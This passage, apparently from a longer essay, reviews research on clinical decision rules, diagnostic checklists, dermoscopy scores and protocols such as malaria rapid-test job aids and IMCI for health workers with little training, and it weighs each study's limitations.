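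With so few injuries, one patient can change the result a great deal. *Pragmatic Strategy Empowering Paramedics to Assess Low-Risk Trauma Patients* (Vaillancourt, Charette and colleagues, 2020) reported 100% sensitivity when the Ottawa study had 3,854 patients. A single missed injury lowered the final figure to 90.9%, with a plausible range of 59% to almost 100%.

Vaillancourt and colleagues also planned a larger trial at 12 other Ontario paramedic services, with one hour of training and a written quiz. They planned a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of services start using the rule on different dates, so researchers can compare services that have started with those still waiting. Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registry entries, lists 3,646 participants, an end date of May 2018 and results posted in October 2025, but no outcome figures. The entry describes only one group of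 patients, whom paramedics assessed with the rule but immobilised in the usual way. If that was the whole trial, it could measure how accurately paramedics applied the rule but not what happened when they acted on it.

In 2017, while the study was still running, Ontario's health ministry allowed paramedics to transport most low-risk patients without a backboard, which may have pre-empted the trial. The Ottawa Hospital calls the trial successful and says that the ministry now plans to let paramedics throughout the province leave off the collar too, if the patient doesn't need one under the rule.

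### Patients examining their own ankles

Blackham and colleagues gave the ankle rules to people with no medical training. They asked 50 patients at an emergency department in Bristol, England, to examine their own injured ankles using an information sheet and the picture questionnaire. A doctor, nurse practitioner or physiotherapist then examined each patient without seeing the answers.

All 50 patients using the sheet found at least one reason to have an X-ray, while the clinicians found at least one for 45 of them. Seven patients had a fracture. Because the patients' answers would have sent everyone for an X-ray, their sensitivity was perfect and their specificity was zero.

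The overall agreement of 90% hides how differently the two sides had answered the separate questions:

| Check | Patient and clinician agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 17 of 50 | −0.32 |
| Outer ankle bone | 39 of 50 | 0.56 |
| Inner ankle bone | 37 of 50 | 0.45 |
| Navicular | 44 of 50 | 0.71 |
| Base of the fifth metatarsal | 35 of 50 | 0.24 |

Patients and clinicians agreed about walking less often than chance would predict (about 25 times in 50), although walking looks like the easiest item on the list. The disagreements went both ways, so patients were not simply exaggerating. Blackham and colleagues suggest that walking is harder to interpret than tenderness. The rule's designers meant anyone who managed four steps, even with a limp, to count as able to walk, but a patient who hobbled to his car in pain may well think he doesn't qualify. Careless answers alone would put kappa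 near zero, not below it, so the patients and clinicians may have understood the question differently, and a clearer question might fix that.

Such mistakes mostly lead to unnecessary X-rays, which are safe but defeat the purpose of the rule. One positive answer is enough to require an X-ray, so a patient who doesn't need one must correctly answer no to all five questions to avoid it. Small error rates add up, as they do in an identification key. If he had a 20% chance of wrongly answering yes to each question, and his mistakes were independent, he would avoid the X-ray only about a third of the time.

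The study was a small pilot at a single hospital, and the researchers did not choose the patients at random. All of the patients had already decided that their injury was worth a trip to hospital. The information sheet told them that clinicians use the rules to decide who gets an X-ray, which gave anyone who wanted an X-ray a reason to report pain. The patients also had little chance to show that they could clear an ankle, because the clinicians cleared only five. Only one clinician examined each patient for the study, so it is unclear how often two clinicians would have disagreed about the same foot.

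Even so, the result does not support the hope that publishing the rules would keep people with sprains at home. Blackham and colleagues thought publishing them might even send more people with sprains to hospital.

### Clinicians who don't use the rules

Trained clinicians often don't use the rules. Kharel, Zadro and colleagues (2023), in *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries*, reviewed 39 studies from 15 countries. In the typical study, 84% of clinicians had heard of the Canadian C-Spine Rule, and 56% said they used it always or most of the time. The corresponding figures were 71% and 57% for the Ottawa ankle rules, and both were 18% for the Ottawa knee rule.

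Awareness of the ankle rules varies widely. In the typical Canadian study, 99% of clinicians knew them, compared with 69% in a French study and 21% in a Spanish one.

Estimates of use also depend on how researchers measure it. In one survey, only 7% of clinicians said they regularly used NEXUS, an American rule for neck injuries. But when researchers checked patients' notes, 77% of cases included the findings that NEXUS requires. A careful doctor would probably note tenderness in the neck anyway, so figures from notes are likely to overstate how often anyone follows the rule.

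Sims and colleagues checked whether 149 X-ray requests at a South Australian hospital followed the knee rule. They counted a request as following the rule if it mentioned at least one of the criteria or stated that the patient met none.

| Who requested the X-ray | Requests | Followed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapists | 26 | 73% |
| Triage nurses | 20 | 65% |
| Junior doctors | 95 | 48% |
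| Consultants | 8 | 37.5% |

Consultants, the most senior doctors, did worst, but they made only eight requests, which is too few to say much about them. Doctors may also have applied the rule without recording that they did. Sims and colleagues suspect that the nurses and physiotherapists had learned such rules in the extra training they need before they can request X-rays.

The missing details made the rule look less accurate. Earlier reviews had put the knee rule's sensitivity at about 99%. When Sims and colleagues applied it to what the request forms recorded, it caught only 17 of 24 fractures, and all seven it missed were on forms from doctors. Some of the seven may have been small fractures that the rule's designers did not intend it to catch. In other cases the doctor had probably seen a reason for the X-ray but not written it on the form.

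## Trials of diagnostic checklists

The neck rule answers one question about one kind of patient. A doctor with a breathless patient faces a wider question, because many diseases cause breathlessness and no short rule covers them all. Most checklists for diagnosis therefore leave the conclusion to their user and only remind her of what she might forget. Ely, Graber and Croskerry, in *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, distinguish three types, which suit different mistakes:

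- A list of possible diagnoses names the diseases that can cause a symptom. It should help a doctor who would otherwise never think of the right one.
- A list of features names the things to inspect, such as the rhythm and the intervals on an ECG. It should help a doctor who would otherwise overlook a finding.
- A general reminder asks the doctor to reconsider, for instance by imagining that the opposite is true. It should help someone who has the necessary knowledge but settled on an answer too soon.

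Few of these checklists have been tested in a good trial. *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error* (Al-Khafaji, Townshend and Townsend, 2022) reviewed 25 of them. An earlier conference version, *Clinical checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, covered 23 studies, only five of which were randomised trials.

### Lists of possible diagnoses

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested a list of diagnoses on 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. For each patient, the student watched a 30-second video of an actor playing the patient, chose from 30 tests, interpreted the results and typed in a diagnosis.

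One group of students had no aid, and another had a prompt to write down all the diagnoses they considered and then rank them. A third group had the prompt plus an alphabetical list of 17 diseases, which included the correct diagnosis for only three of the six patients. The researchers warned this group that the list might be incomplete.

| Aid | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Time per patient |
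|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt only | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Prompt and list, right disease on it | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| Prompt and list, right disease missing | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

The list helped by suggesting diseases that students would not have thought of on their own. When the right disease was on it, they included that disease among their candidates 89% of the time, compared with 69% for students who had only the prompt. The list didn't make them investigate more thoroughly, since all the groups ordered about the same number of tests and chose equally relevant ones.

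The drop from 49% to 43% when the correct disease was missing from the checklist could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for case difficulty, Kämmer and colleagues could not rule out any effect between a 15-point loss and a 9-point gain. Some harm is still plausible, because a student given 17 diseases to consider has less reason to think of others. These students were also more confident than unaided students but no more accurate, and a doctor who feels sure is less likely to ask for help.

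If 75% and 43% are the true figures, such a list improves average accuracy as long as it contains the right disease for more than about 19% of patients:

0.75 × 0.19 + 0.43 × 0.81 ≈ 0.49

Most lists should manage that easily. But patients lose out if the list's writer omitted their disease, probably because it is rare, and doctors may well tend to miss those diseases anyway.

Other trials have had mixed results. *Content-Specific Checklists*, a table of trials from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, includes a 2013 experiment by Shimizu and colleagues in which a list of diagnoses made medical students more accurate, particularly on difficult cases. In *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of trainees in oral and facial surgery, such lists made no significant difference, but level of training did.

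### Lists of features

Most trials of feature lists have used ECGs, where accuracy has plenty of room to improve. *EYE-ECG* cites a meta-analysis of 78 studies in which average accuracy was 42% for medical students and 75% for cardiologists.

In *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer (2013) asked 15 cardiology fellows (doctors training as heart specialists) to interpret 12 difficult ECGs. The fellows then rechecked six ECGs without a checklist and the other six with one, which covered the rate, the rhythm, the size of each heart chamber, signs of poor blood supply and the intervals. They corrected 1.8% of their errors without the checklist and 19.2% with it. With the checklist, they improved 19 of 89 readings and made four worse. They always used the checklist last and on different ECGs, so practice or easier ECGs may explain part of the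 difference.

In *Finding and fixing mistakes* (Sibbald, De Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2014), the same team tried a similar list on less experienced people. The 44 participants each interpreted ten ECGs and then checked their answers against the list.

| Participants | Errors before the list | Errors after | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 medical students | 32.4 | 29.8 | 8.0% |
| 20 residents | 30.5 | 28.9 | 5.2% |
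| 8 cardiology fellows | 16.5 | 16.0 | 3.0% |

Counted in errors, the list closed about a sixth of the gap between the students and the fellows:

(32.4 − 29.8) / (32.4 − 16.5) = 0.16

According to the paper's abstract, novices benefited disproportionately, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The students also had twice as many errors to correct as the fellows. Nobody took a second look without the checklist, so even the small gain may not be due to the checklist.

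A larger experiment included the missing control group. In *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 40 first-year residents and 21 more senior trainees to check 20 ECGs with a checklist of ECG features, a checklist about biases, or only an instruction to check carefully. Neither checklist made a significant difference. First-year residents averaged about 1.7 errors per ECG with the plain instruction and 1.4 with either checklist, while senior trainees averaged about 0.6 in all three groups. Participants revised only 97 of 1,220 readings, and the average number of errors in those readings barely changed, from 1.87 to 1.86.

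The 2013 ECGs were harder, which left more errors to find and may explain the better result. Together, these trials don't show that novices gain more than experts. A novice may not recognise the signs on the checklist, and an expert who would recognise them is less likely to have overlooked them.

The newest trial tested doctors who read ECGs only occasionally. Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, sent ten children's ECGs to 31 primary care paediatricians in the Balearic Islands. Five of the ECGs showed a condition that can cause sudden death. Paediatricians with a ten-item checklist recognised the danger in 72.5% of their readings of these five ECGs, compared with 79.2% for those without one. Specificity was 83.3% with the checklist and 79.8% without. Neither difference was significant. The researchers had hoped for a gain of 15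 points.

Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that a checklist may not be enough for people who lack specialist knowledge. Their list supports this, because its items take skill to answer. For one item, users must judge whether the QT interval, corrected for heart rate, exceeds 0.44 seconds in a boy or 0.46 in a girl, so a doctor who measures the interval badly can tick the wrong box. The list also doesn't mention frequent premature ventricular contractions (extra beats that start in the lower chambers), although one of the five dangerous ECGs showed them. As in Berlin, users had to diagnose something that the list left out.

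Trials with other kinds of material have also had mixed results. In a 2017 trial listed in the AHRQ table, medical students detected 41.9% of abnormalities on chest X-rays without a checklist and 50.1% with one. In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, therapists who used checklists were less likely to diagnose a mental disorder in someone who had none, but could be more likely to miss a real one. This seems to be at least partly because the therapists who used checklists had a higher threshold for diagnosing anything.

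McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, had 14 radiographers interpret five sets of bone X-rays with an AI system that highlighted suspicious areas. The radiographers then repeated the task with a checklist whose main purposes included keeping them from relying too much on the AI. Eleven kept the same score and three did worse. But the researchers had chosen only X-rays that the AI had diagnosed correctly, although its accuracy on clinical images was 57%. The study therefore could not test whether the checklist helps radiographers reject wrong AI answers.

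### Reminders to think again

General reminders are attractive because the same card could be used for every patient. They are based on research on cognitive biases, such as the tendency to look for evidence that confirms a first guess.

In the 2019 ECG experiment, half the traces came with notes that suggested a wrong diagnosis. For example, one patient's notes mentioned a nurse's concern about atrial fibrillation when the trace showed a different rhythm. The reminder asked participants whether any cognitive bias had affected their judgment and named five to consider. On the traces with misleading notes, first-year residents made 1.84 errors with the plain instruction, 1.75 with the reminder and 1.34 with the feature list. The misleading notes clearly led to more errors, but there was no reliable evidence that the reminder protected anyone from their effect.

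*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested SLOW, a reminder to ask whether one is sure, look for what is lacking, consider the opposite and imagine the worst case. Doctors and medical students solved ten written cases online, each designed to trigger a bias. Those with the reminder got 2.8 right on average and those without it 3.1, a difference that could easily be chance. Those with the reminder did not take significantly longer, so it may not have slowed them down. About three quarters of the people who signed up dropped out or gave unusable answers, which makes the trial weak evidence. In separate interviews, users felt that SLOW had made them more careful and accurate, but their impressions are a poor guide to whether it works.

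The prompt in Kämmer's experiment, another general reminder, raised accuracy by four points, which was not significant. Shimizu's experiment also tested a reminder about biases and found no significant benefit.

Sibbald and colleagues offer two reasons for these failures. People who are making a mistake usually don't know it, so they see no need to reconsider. Even someone who correctly suspects a bias can't fix the diagnosis without knowing the right one. Non-experts are especially likely to lack that knowledge.

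### Scoring a mole

Lists of features usually leave the user to decide what the findings mean together, but dermatologists have written scores for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that can look like an ordinary mole. The user examines the mole with a dermatoscope, an instrument that shows structures beneath the skin's surface. According to *Automated Dermoscopy Image Analysis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, one purpose of the scores was to shorten the time non-experts need to learn this technique.

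The best-known score is the ABCD rule. In the naked-eye version, the letters stand for asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. In the dermoscopy version, the D stands for "different structures". According to *A Comparison of Skin Lesions' Diagnoses*, the dermoscopy version gives a mole up to 2 points for asymmetry, further points if its pattern ends abruptly at the edge, and further points for the number of colours present from a list of six. It weights the four scores and adds them up.

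Two simpler scores are easier to follow through an example. The three-point checklist gives one point each for asymmetry of colour and structure, an irregular network of brown lines, and blue-white areas. Two points make the mole suspicious. The seven-point checklist, which *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers* describes, gives 2 points for each of three major signs and 1 for each of four minor ones, and three points make the mole suspicious. An invented mole might score as follows:

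| What the user sees | Three-point checklist | Seven-point checklist |
|---|---|---|
| The halves differ in colour and structure | 1 | not scored |
| The network of brown lines is irregular | 1 | 2 |
| There are irregular dots | not scored | 1 |
| There are no blue-white areas | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 (suspicious) | 3 (suspicious) |

A user who thought the network looked normal would score the mole 1 on either checklist and leave it alone. The result can therefore depend on whether the user knows how irregular a network must be to count.

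*Dermoscopy for melanoma detection and triage in primary care* describes a test of such scores by Bourne and colleagues. Four primary care doctors judged 50 images using three scores and their own clinical assessment. Nine of the images showed melanomas, so the doctors had 36 chances to find one with each method. The fourth column below gives the number of melanomas they would have found by picking the same number of images at random.

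| Method | Chosen for biopsy, of 200 | Melanomas found, of 36 | Expected from random choice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINCK, a newer score | 131 | 33 | 24 | 65.5% |
| Three-point checklist | 105 | 19 | 19 | 48.3% |
| Menzies method | 71 | 16 | 13 | 63.9% |
| Own clinical assessment | 74 | 9 | 13 | 65.0% |

The four doctors were about equally accurate overall with BLINCK and with their own assessment, but with BLINCK they detected melanomas 33 times in total, compared with 9. Part of that gain came from choosing far more images for biopsy, but they still found clearly more melanomas than they would have by choosing the same number of images at random. With the three-point checklist, they did no better than random choice. The study had only four doctors and nine melanomas, so another study could well rank the methods differently. The doctors also saw the same images with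 every method, so familiarity may have improved their results with the later methods.

The images were hard to diagnose because eight of the nine melanomas had not yet grown beyond the top layer of the skin. *Issues in Melanoma Detection* calls the three-point checklist highly sensitive when non-experts use it but adds that it tends to miss thinner melanomas. In *Dermoscopy of Small Diameter Melanomas with the Diagnostic Feasibility of Selected Algorithms*, a revised seven-point checklist detected 98% of melanomas wider than 5 mm but only 60% of smaller ones. Early dermoscopy researchers may not have noticed such limits. According to *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma*, the melanomas pictured in an influential 1987 paper were so large that a doctor could have diagnosed them without a dermatoscope.

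Experts often use pattern analysis, judging all the features of a mole together without adding up points. The study of small melanomas cites a comparison by Dika and colleagues on thin melanomas of the leg. A modified form of pattern analysis detected 64% of them, the seven-point checklist 62%, the Menzies method 57% and the ABCD rule 43%. These figures are only sensitivities, so the ABCD rule may have made up for some of its misses by raising fewer false alarms. The seven-point checklist detected nearly as many melanomas as pattern analysis, so using points need not lose much, at least when the person scoring can see the signs.

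Experience makes a large difference to whether people can see them. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports a 2025 meta-analysis of 100 studies of melanoma diagnosis with dermoscopy:

| Readers | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced dermatologists | 85.7% | 81.3% |
| Inexperienced dermatologists | 78.0% | 69.5% |
| Primary care doctors | 49.5% | 91.3% |

Inexperienced dermatologists did worse on both measures, so they were poorer at telling melanomas from harmless moles. Primary care doctors missed half the melanomas but raised fewer false alarms than the experts. Some of their shortfall therefore comes from reluctance to diagnose melanoma, which a score with a low threshold could correct. These averages don't show how much any particular score helps. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* says that novices without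 formal training are commonly no more accurate with a dermatoscope than with the naked eye.

### Findings that someone has to gather

Someone had already picked out and photographed the moles in Bourne's study. A doctor seeing a patient first has to decide which of perhaps dozens of moles to examine closely, and a score can't help with one she overlooks. *Melanoma Detection by Non-Specialists* included this step. An experienced dermatologist and a medical student with a month's training both searched full-body scans of 50 patients for suspicious moles. But the researchers applied the ABCD rule only to moles that both had picked out, so the scores could not measure the effect of any mole the student had overlooked.

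The ECG trials also gave everyone a finished trace, and SLOW's users had a written case. Kämmer's students had to choose their tests, but each result appeared when they clicked. They didn't have to get a clear history from a frightened patient or find the right place to put a stethoscope.

Sibbald and colleagues had internal medicine residents examine a cardiac simulator, a dummy with realistic heart sounds, make a diagnosis and then go through a checklist of the main parts of a heart examination. According to the AHRQ table, their accuracy was 46% before the checklist and 51% after it. AHRQ PSNet, the agency's patient safety site, reports that only residents who could examine the simulator again improved. The checklist evidently didn't help those who had to rely on memory, so a doctor may need to use such a list while the patient is still in the room.

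The benefit of diagnostic checklists may be small. The AHRQ table lists one trial in real clinics. In that 2015 study, Ely and Graber gave primary care doctors lists of possible diagnoses and found no significant difference. Most patients in primary care probably have something common that their doctor would think of anyway. A list can only help with the other patients, so a trial would need a great many patients to detect a benefit.

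## Protocols for health workers with little training

A diagnostic checklist reminds doctors of things they mostly know already. Many villages in Africa and South Asia have no doctor, and the person who sees a feverish child may be a nurse working alone or a volunteer with a few days' training. Health ministries give these workers written protocols, partly to make up for training the ministries can't afford to provide. Some protocols cover a single test, and others cover nearly everything that might be wrong with a child.

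### How a malaria poster came about

A rapid malaria test is a plastic cassette that detects traces of the parasite in a drop of blood. The user pricks the patient's finger, puts the blood in one well and a few drops of buffer solution in another, waits 15 minutes and looks for lines. A control line shows that the test worked. If a second line also appears, even faintly, the patient has malaria.

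Zambian volunteers in a study by Harvey and colleagues did 57% of the test's steps correctly with the manufacturer's leaflet and 80% with a job aid. Harvey and colleagues designed the job aid with the help of its future users. They demonstrated the test to groups of community health workers, asked which steps other workers would find difficult, drafted a poster, and revised it after a second round of groups. The poster showed the 15-minute wait as a clock face with the minute hand moving, whereas the leaflet mentioned it in half a line.

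The poster also included a technique that the leaflet left out. The test came with a plastic loop, about 2 mm across, for collecting blood. If the user holds the patient's fingertip up and dips the loop from above, blood tends to coat the rim without filling the hole, so the loop collects too little for the test. Professional health workers had found by trial and error that turning the finger down and collecting the drop from below works better. In Collins's terms, this knowledge was relational, because anyone could write it down once somebody had noticed it.

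### What the poster fixed and what took practice

Each of the 79 volunteers tested three patients with fever, and an observer's scores for the third test gave the results. Some of the steps were:

| Step | Leaflet | Poster | Poster and three hours' training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the blood in the right well | 72% | 95% | 100% |
| Added six drops of buffer | 81% | 100% | 96% |
| Waited 15 minutes | 70% | 90% | 92% |
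| Filled the loop with blood | 63% | 90% | 73% |
| Checked the expiry date | 21% | 67% | 96% |
| Recorded the result | 62% | 38% | 73% |

These steps, apart from recording the result, determine whether the test gives a valid answer. The poster raised the average for these steps from 61% to 89%, and training added only three points, which could be chance. Some volunteers with the leaflet used alcohol instead of buffer or mopped up the blood with an alcohol swab, but nobody with the poster made either mistake.

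Training mattered more for the safe handling of blood and sharp objects, where the average was 58% with the leaflet, 80% with the poster and 95% after the course. Trainees had practised on one another while an instructor coached them, but even they had trouble drawing blood. Some volunteers rested the lancet on the skin and pushed instead of stabbing, and others squeezed the finger in a way that reduced the flow. Recording dropped with the poster, perhaps mostly because some volunteers had no register to write in.

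Reading the result also took practice. The most common mistake was to call a faint positive or an invalid test negative. Across ten photographs, volunteers made this mistake an average of 2.3 times with the leaflet, 1.7 times with the poster and 0.3 times after training. Nobody with the leaflet read all ten correctly, compared with 7 of 21 people with the poster and 16 of 26 after training. The trained group had already practised on similar photographs in a quiz during the course.

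Harvey and colleagues did not assign volunteers to the groups at random. Only 6% of the leaflet group had finished secondary school, compared with 19% of the poster group and 35% of the trained group. Adjusting for education, age, sex and experience hardly changed the scores, but the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways. The study also had no expert benchmark. It does show that a poster can produce most of the improvement on some steps and little on others, and that a few hours of practice can produce much of the rest, as it did for users of the chipmunk key.

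### A year in the village

Harvey's volunteers took their test right after seeing the poster or finishing the course. In *Community Health Workers Use Malaria Rapid Diagnostic Tests (RDTs) Safely and Accurately*, Counihan, Harvey and colleagues (2012) followed 65 other Zambian workers for a year. After half a day's training, the workers went home with the job aid and a supply of tests, and observers visited them three times.

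| | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who did every critical step correctly | 40% | 62% | 80% |
| Workers who collected the right amount of blood | 53% | 63% | 61% |
| Strong positives read correctly in photographs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint positives read correctly in photographs | 90% | 97% | 77% |

Most of the workers' skills improved with use, and the triage nurses who applied the Canadian C-Spine Rule also made their serious mistakes early on. But the workers got worse at reading faint positives, which is worrying because a patient with a faint line has malaria and may go home without treatment. Malaria was uncommon in the district, so the workers may have seen too few faint lines to stay in practice. They received a photographic guide to the results at the three-month visit, which might explain why they did better at six months.

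The improvement in the other steps may not be entirely due to practice. Observers were supposed to step in only when someone was in danger, but they sometimes corrected workers in less clear cases. They also gave a day's notice of each visit. The job aid's contribution over the year is also hard to judge, because many workers avoided looking at it during visits, thinking they were being tested on what they could do without it.

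### One child and the childhood illness protocol

The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF introduced a much more ambitious protocol in the 1990s, called Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI). It is a set of charts for assessing and treating sick children under five, and more than 100 countries have adopted it. Health workers usually learn it on an 11-day course of classroom work and clinical practice (Horwood, Voce and colleagues, 2009, *Experiences of training and implementation of integrated management of childhood illness (IMCI)*).

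Suppose a mother brings in a two-year-old boy who has been coughing for two days. In outline, the health worker does the following:

1. She looks for danger signs. She asks whether he can drink, whether he vomits everything and whether he has had convulsions, and checks that he is not lethargic or unconscious. With any of these signs, he needs to go to hospital urgently.
2. She asks about the main symptoms, which are cough or difficult breathing, diarrhoea, fever and ear problems. He has only the cough, so she counts his breaths for a full minute and watches whether his lower chest draws in as he inhales.
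3. She classifies the illness. At his age, 40 breaths a minute or more is fast. If she counts 46, she classifies him as having pneumonia. If she counts 34 and his chest does not draw in, he has a cough or cold.
4. She checks him for malnutrition and anaemia by weighing him, putting a measuring tape around his upper arm and looking for pallor. She also checks his vaccinations.
5. She treats what she has found. Pneumonia calls for an antibiotic and a cold does not.

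The boy's treatment depends almost entirely on one count of his breaths. The worker doesn't need a stethoscope, an X-ray or any knowledge of what pneumonia does to the lungs. But if she guesses the count or takes it while he is crying, she may give him an antibiotic he doesn't need or send him home with an infection that could kill him.

### Short training against long training

If the charts contain the expertise, health workers with little schooling should use them about as well as workers with much more. *How much does quality of child care vary between health workers* (Huicho, Scherpbier and colleagues, 2008) compared the two groups in Bangladesh, Brazil, Tanzania and Uganda. All the workers had taken the IMCI course. The better-educated group had more than four years of education after secondary school in Brazil, and more than three in the other countries. A supervisor re-examined each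 child to determine what the worker should have found and done.

On most measures, workers with less training did at least as well as those with longer training. In Brazil they managed 84% of children correctly, compared with 58% for the longer-trained workers. In Uganda the figures were 33% and 23%. In Tanzania the longer-trained workers assessed children somewhat more completely, and in Bangladesh the two groups performed about the same.

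This is good evidence that a health service can give the protocol to staff with less training without lowering the quality of care. It is weaker evidence that the protocol made the groups equal, because Huicho and colleagues had no comparison group without IMCI training. They also did not assign patients to workers at random, so the longer-trained staff may have seen more complicated cases. In Uganda, the workers with less training matched their better-educated colleagues but still mismanaged two thirds of the children. Neither group came close to expert accuracy when measured against the supervisor.

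*Improving facility-based care for sick children in Uganda* (Pariyo, Gouws and colleagues, 2005) compared health workers who had taken the course with those who had not. The trained workers gave significantly better care, but the standard was still low.

### Knowing what to do and doing it

Clarke-Deelder, Amor Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Know-do gaps in the clinical management of childhood illness*, checked whether workers depart from the protocol because they have forgotten it, using data from 2013 to 2015 on 852 health workers in Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria. Interviewers asked the workers how they would treat imaginary patients, and observers watched the same workers treat real ones.

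The difference was largest in Nigeria, where most of the workers were community health workers. In the interviews, 86% of them said they would give a malaria drug to a patient with malaria. In the clinic, they prescribed one to only 52% of the children they diagnosed with malaria. Across the three countries, lack of knowledge accounted for at most 40% of the missed treatments for any illness studied.

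However, workers gave antibiotics to real children more often than they recommended them for the imaginary child with pneumonia. In Burundi, 81% of workers recommended an antibiotic for the imaginary child, but 95% of real children diagnosed with pneumonia or a similar infection received one. In the Congo, the figures were 72% and 81%. Workers who hand out antibiotics by habit will score well on this measure whether or not they know the protocol.

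### Protocols on a screen

Software that requires an answer to each question before moving on might help workers who know the protocol but skip parts of it. Several groups have turned IMCI into software that displays the questions in order, classifies the illness from the answers and proposes a treatment. The worker still has to examine the child.

Horwood, Haskins and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (eIMCI)*, tested such a program in South Africa. They randomly assigned clinics to the electronic or the paper version and chose one IMCI-trained nurse from each clinic. An expert nurse reassessed each of the 291 children. When two of these experts examined the same 12 children, they agreed on 94% of classifications, so the benchmark was fairly reliable.

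| | Electronic | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Children with a cough classified correctly | 75% | 89% |
| Children with fever classified correctly | 36% | 67% |
| All children classified correctly for anaemia | 98% | 60% |
| Children given unnecessary medicine | 32% | 14% |

The program required nurses to complete every section, but it showed the questions about a symptom only if the nurse had ticked that symptom at the start. Nurses using the computer misclassified 28 children with fever, and for 27 of them they had recorded no fever. Nurses with little computer experience may have found it hard to go back when a mother mentioned the fever later.

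Only one child in the electronic group had anaemia, and the nurse missed it, so the program's favourable figure for anaemia is little evidence that it helped. Nearly all the correct answers were "no", which a nurse could enter without examining the child. The program did help with malnutrition, where it calculated whether a child's weight was right for their height. Nurses using it found six of seven moderately malnourished children, while those using paper found none of six.

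Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (*A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, 2024) sent observers to watch 450 consultations in Tanzania, half of them in clinics with a program called ePOCT+. The observers looked for 14 of the main IMCI checks. Clinicians with the program did 46% of them on average, compared with 26% for clinicians without it. Those with the program counted the breaths of 29% of the children who needed it, versus 8% without the program, and asked about convulsions in 33% of consultations, versus 7%.

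Those gains are real but surprisingly small, given that the program required an answer about convulsions before it would continue, and clinicians used it from start to finish in 95% of the consultations. They must have entered many answers without asking the question, so making a field compulsory does not ensure that clinicians examine the child.

ePOCT+ had a much larger effect on prescriptions. In the main Tanzanian trial, *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, which covered more than 44,000 consultations, clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 23% of consultations at clinics with the program and 70% at the others. Children were no more likely to be still unwell a week later. Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, found a similar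 drop in Rwanda, from 71% to 25% of the consultations that clinicians completed on the tablet.

The effect in Rwanda also lasted. In clinics that used the program for ten months, the antibiotic rate was 25% in the first five months and 28% in the next five. Clinicians completed about three quarters of cases on the tablet in both periods. Hospital admissions were rare, but about twice as common with the program as in the comparison clinics. The trial was not randomised, and clinics that switched to the program halfway through showed no clear rise in admissions, so the difference may reflect sicker patients.

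### What a working programme reveals

Harvey's experiment could separate the effect of a poster from that of a course because the groups received different combinations of the two. The ePOCT+ trials can't separate the effects of their components, because clinics with the program also got extra blood tests, a device for measuring blood oxygen, visits from mentors and a display comparing their prescribing with other clinics'. The mentors concentrated on antibiotics, which may be why prescribing changed much more than examination did.

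But experimenters who give every participant a complete kit won't find out that kits run out in practice. The workers in Counihan's study often couldn't get new tests, sometimes because the local clinic had none and sometimes, it seems, because nobody had told its manager about the scheme. As far as the researchers knew, no local supervisor visited all year. Being observed can also change how health workers behave. Tanzanian clinicians used ePOCT+ in 95% of consultations with an observer in the room, but in only 76% of consultations in the wider trial.

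### Following a protocol and being right

Researchers often measure adherence, the share of a protocol's steps that workers carry out, because it is easier to observe than accuracy. But workers with the same adherence can differ greatly in accuracy. Two workers who each do 13 of Tan's 14 checks both score 93%, but if one skips the child's height and the other skips the breathing rate, only the first can tell whether a coughing two-year-old has pneumonia.

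A worker can also complete every step but do it badly. *Identifying clinical skill gaps of healthcare workers* (Karoui, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2025) describes 188 observed consultations in Rwandan health centres that used the ePOCT+ program. Staff weighed most of the children, but in 70% of consultations they did it incorrectly, usually because the child was wearing heavy clothes. In 69% of the cases where the program called for an arm measurement, they took it incorrectly, nearly always by putting the tape in the wrong place. The researchers had picked the ten centres with the most irregular records, so these figures are probably worse than average. In many centres, reception staff with minimal training took the measurements and a nurse typed them in later. The program would process a wrong weight the same way as a correct one, so a heavy coat could hide malnutrition.

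Skipping a step is not always a mistake. Tan and colleagues describe a two-year-old with a cough and runny nose who smiles and plays in the consulting room and has no fever or trouble breathing. An experienced clinician may reasonably decide that he is very unlikely to have any danger signs and skip the questions about them. This would lower her adherence score without making her less accurate. A beginner who skips the same questions has less to go on, so the same score could reflect good judgment in one worker and carelessness in another.

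A worker who follows a protocol perfectly is still only as accurate as the protocol. The supervisors in Huicho's study and the experts in Horwood's trial judged children by IMCI's own rules, so a "correct" classification was the one a careful user of the charts would reach. The charts have known gaps. *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms* (Beynon, Mhalu and colleagues, 2025) reports that IMCI's signs do not reliably reveal low blood oxygen, an important predictor of death.

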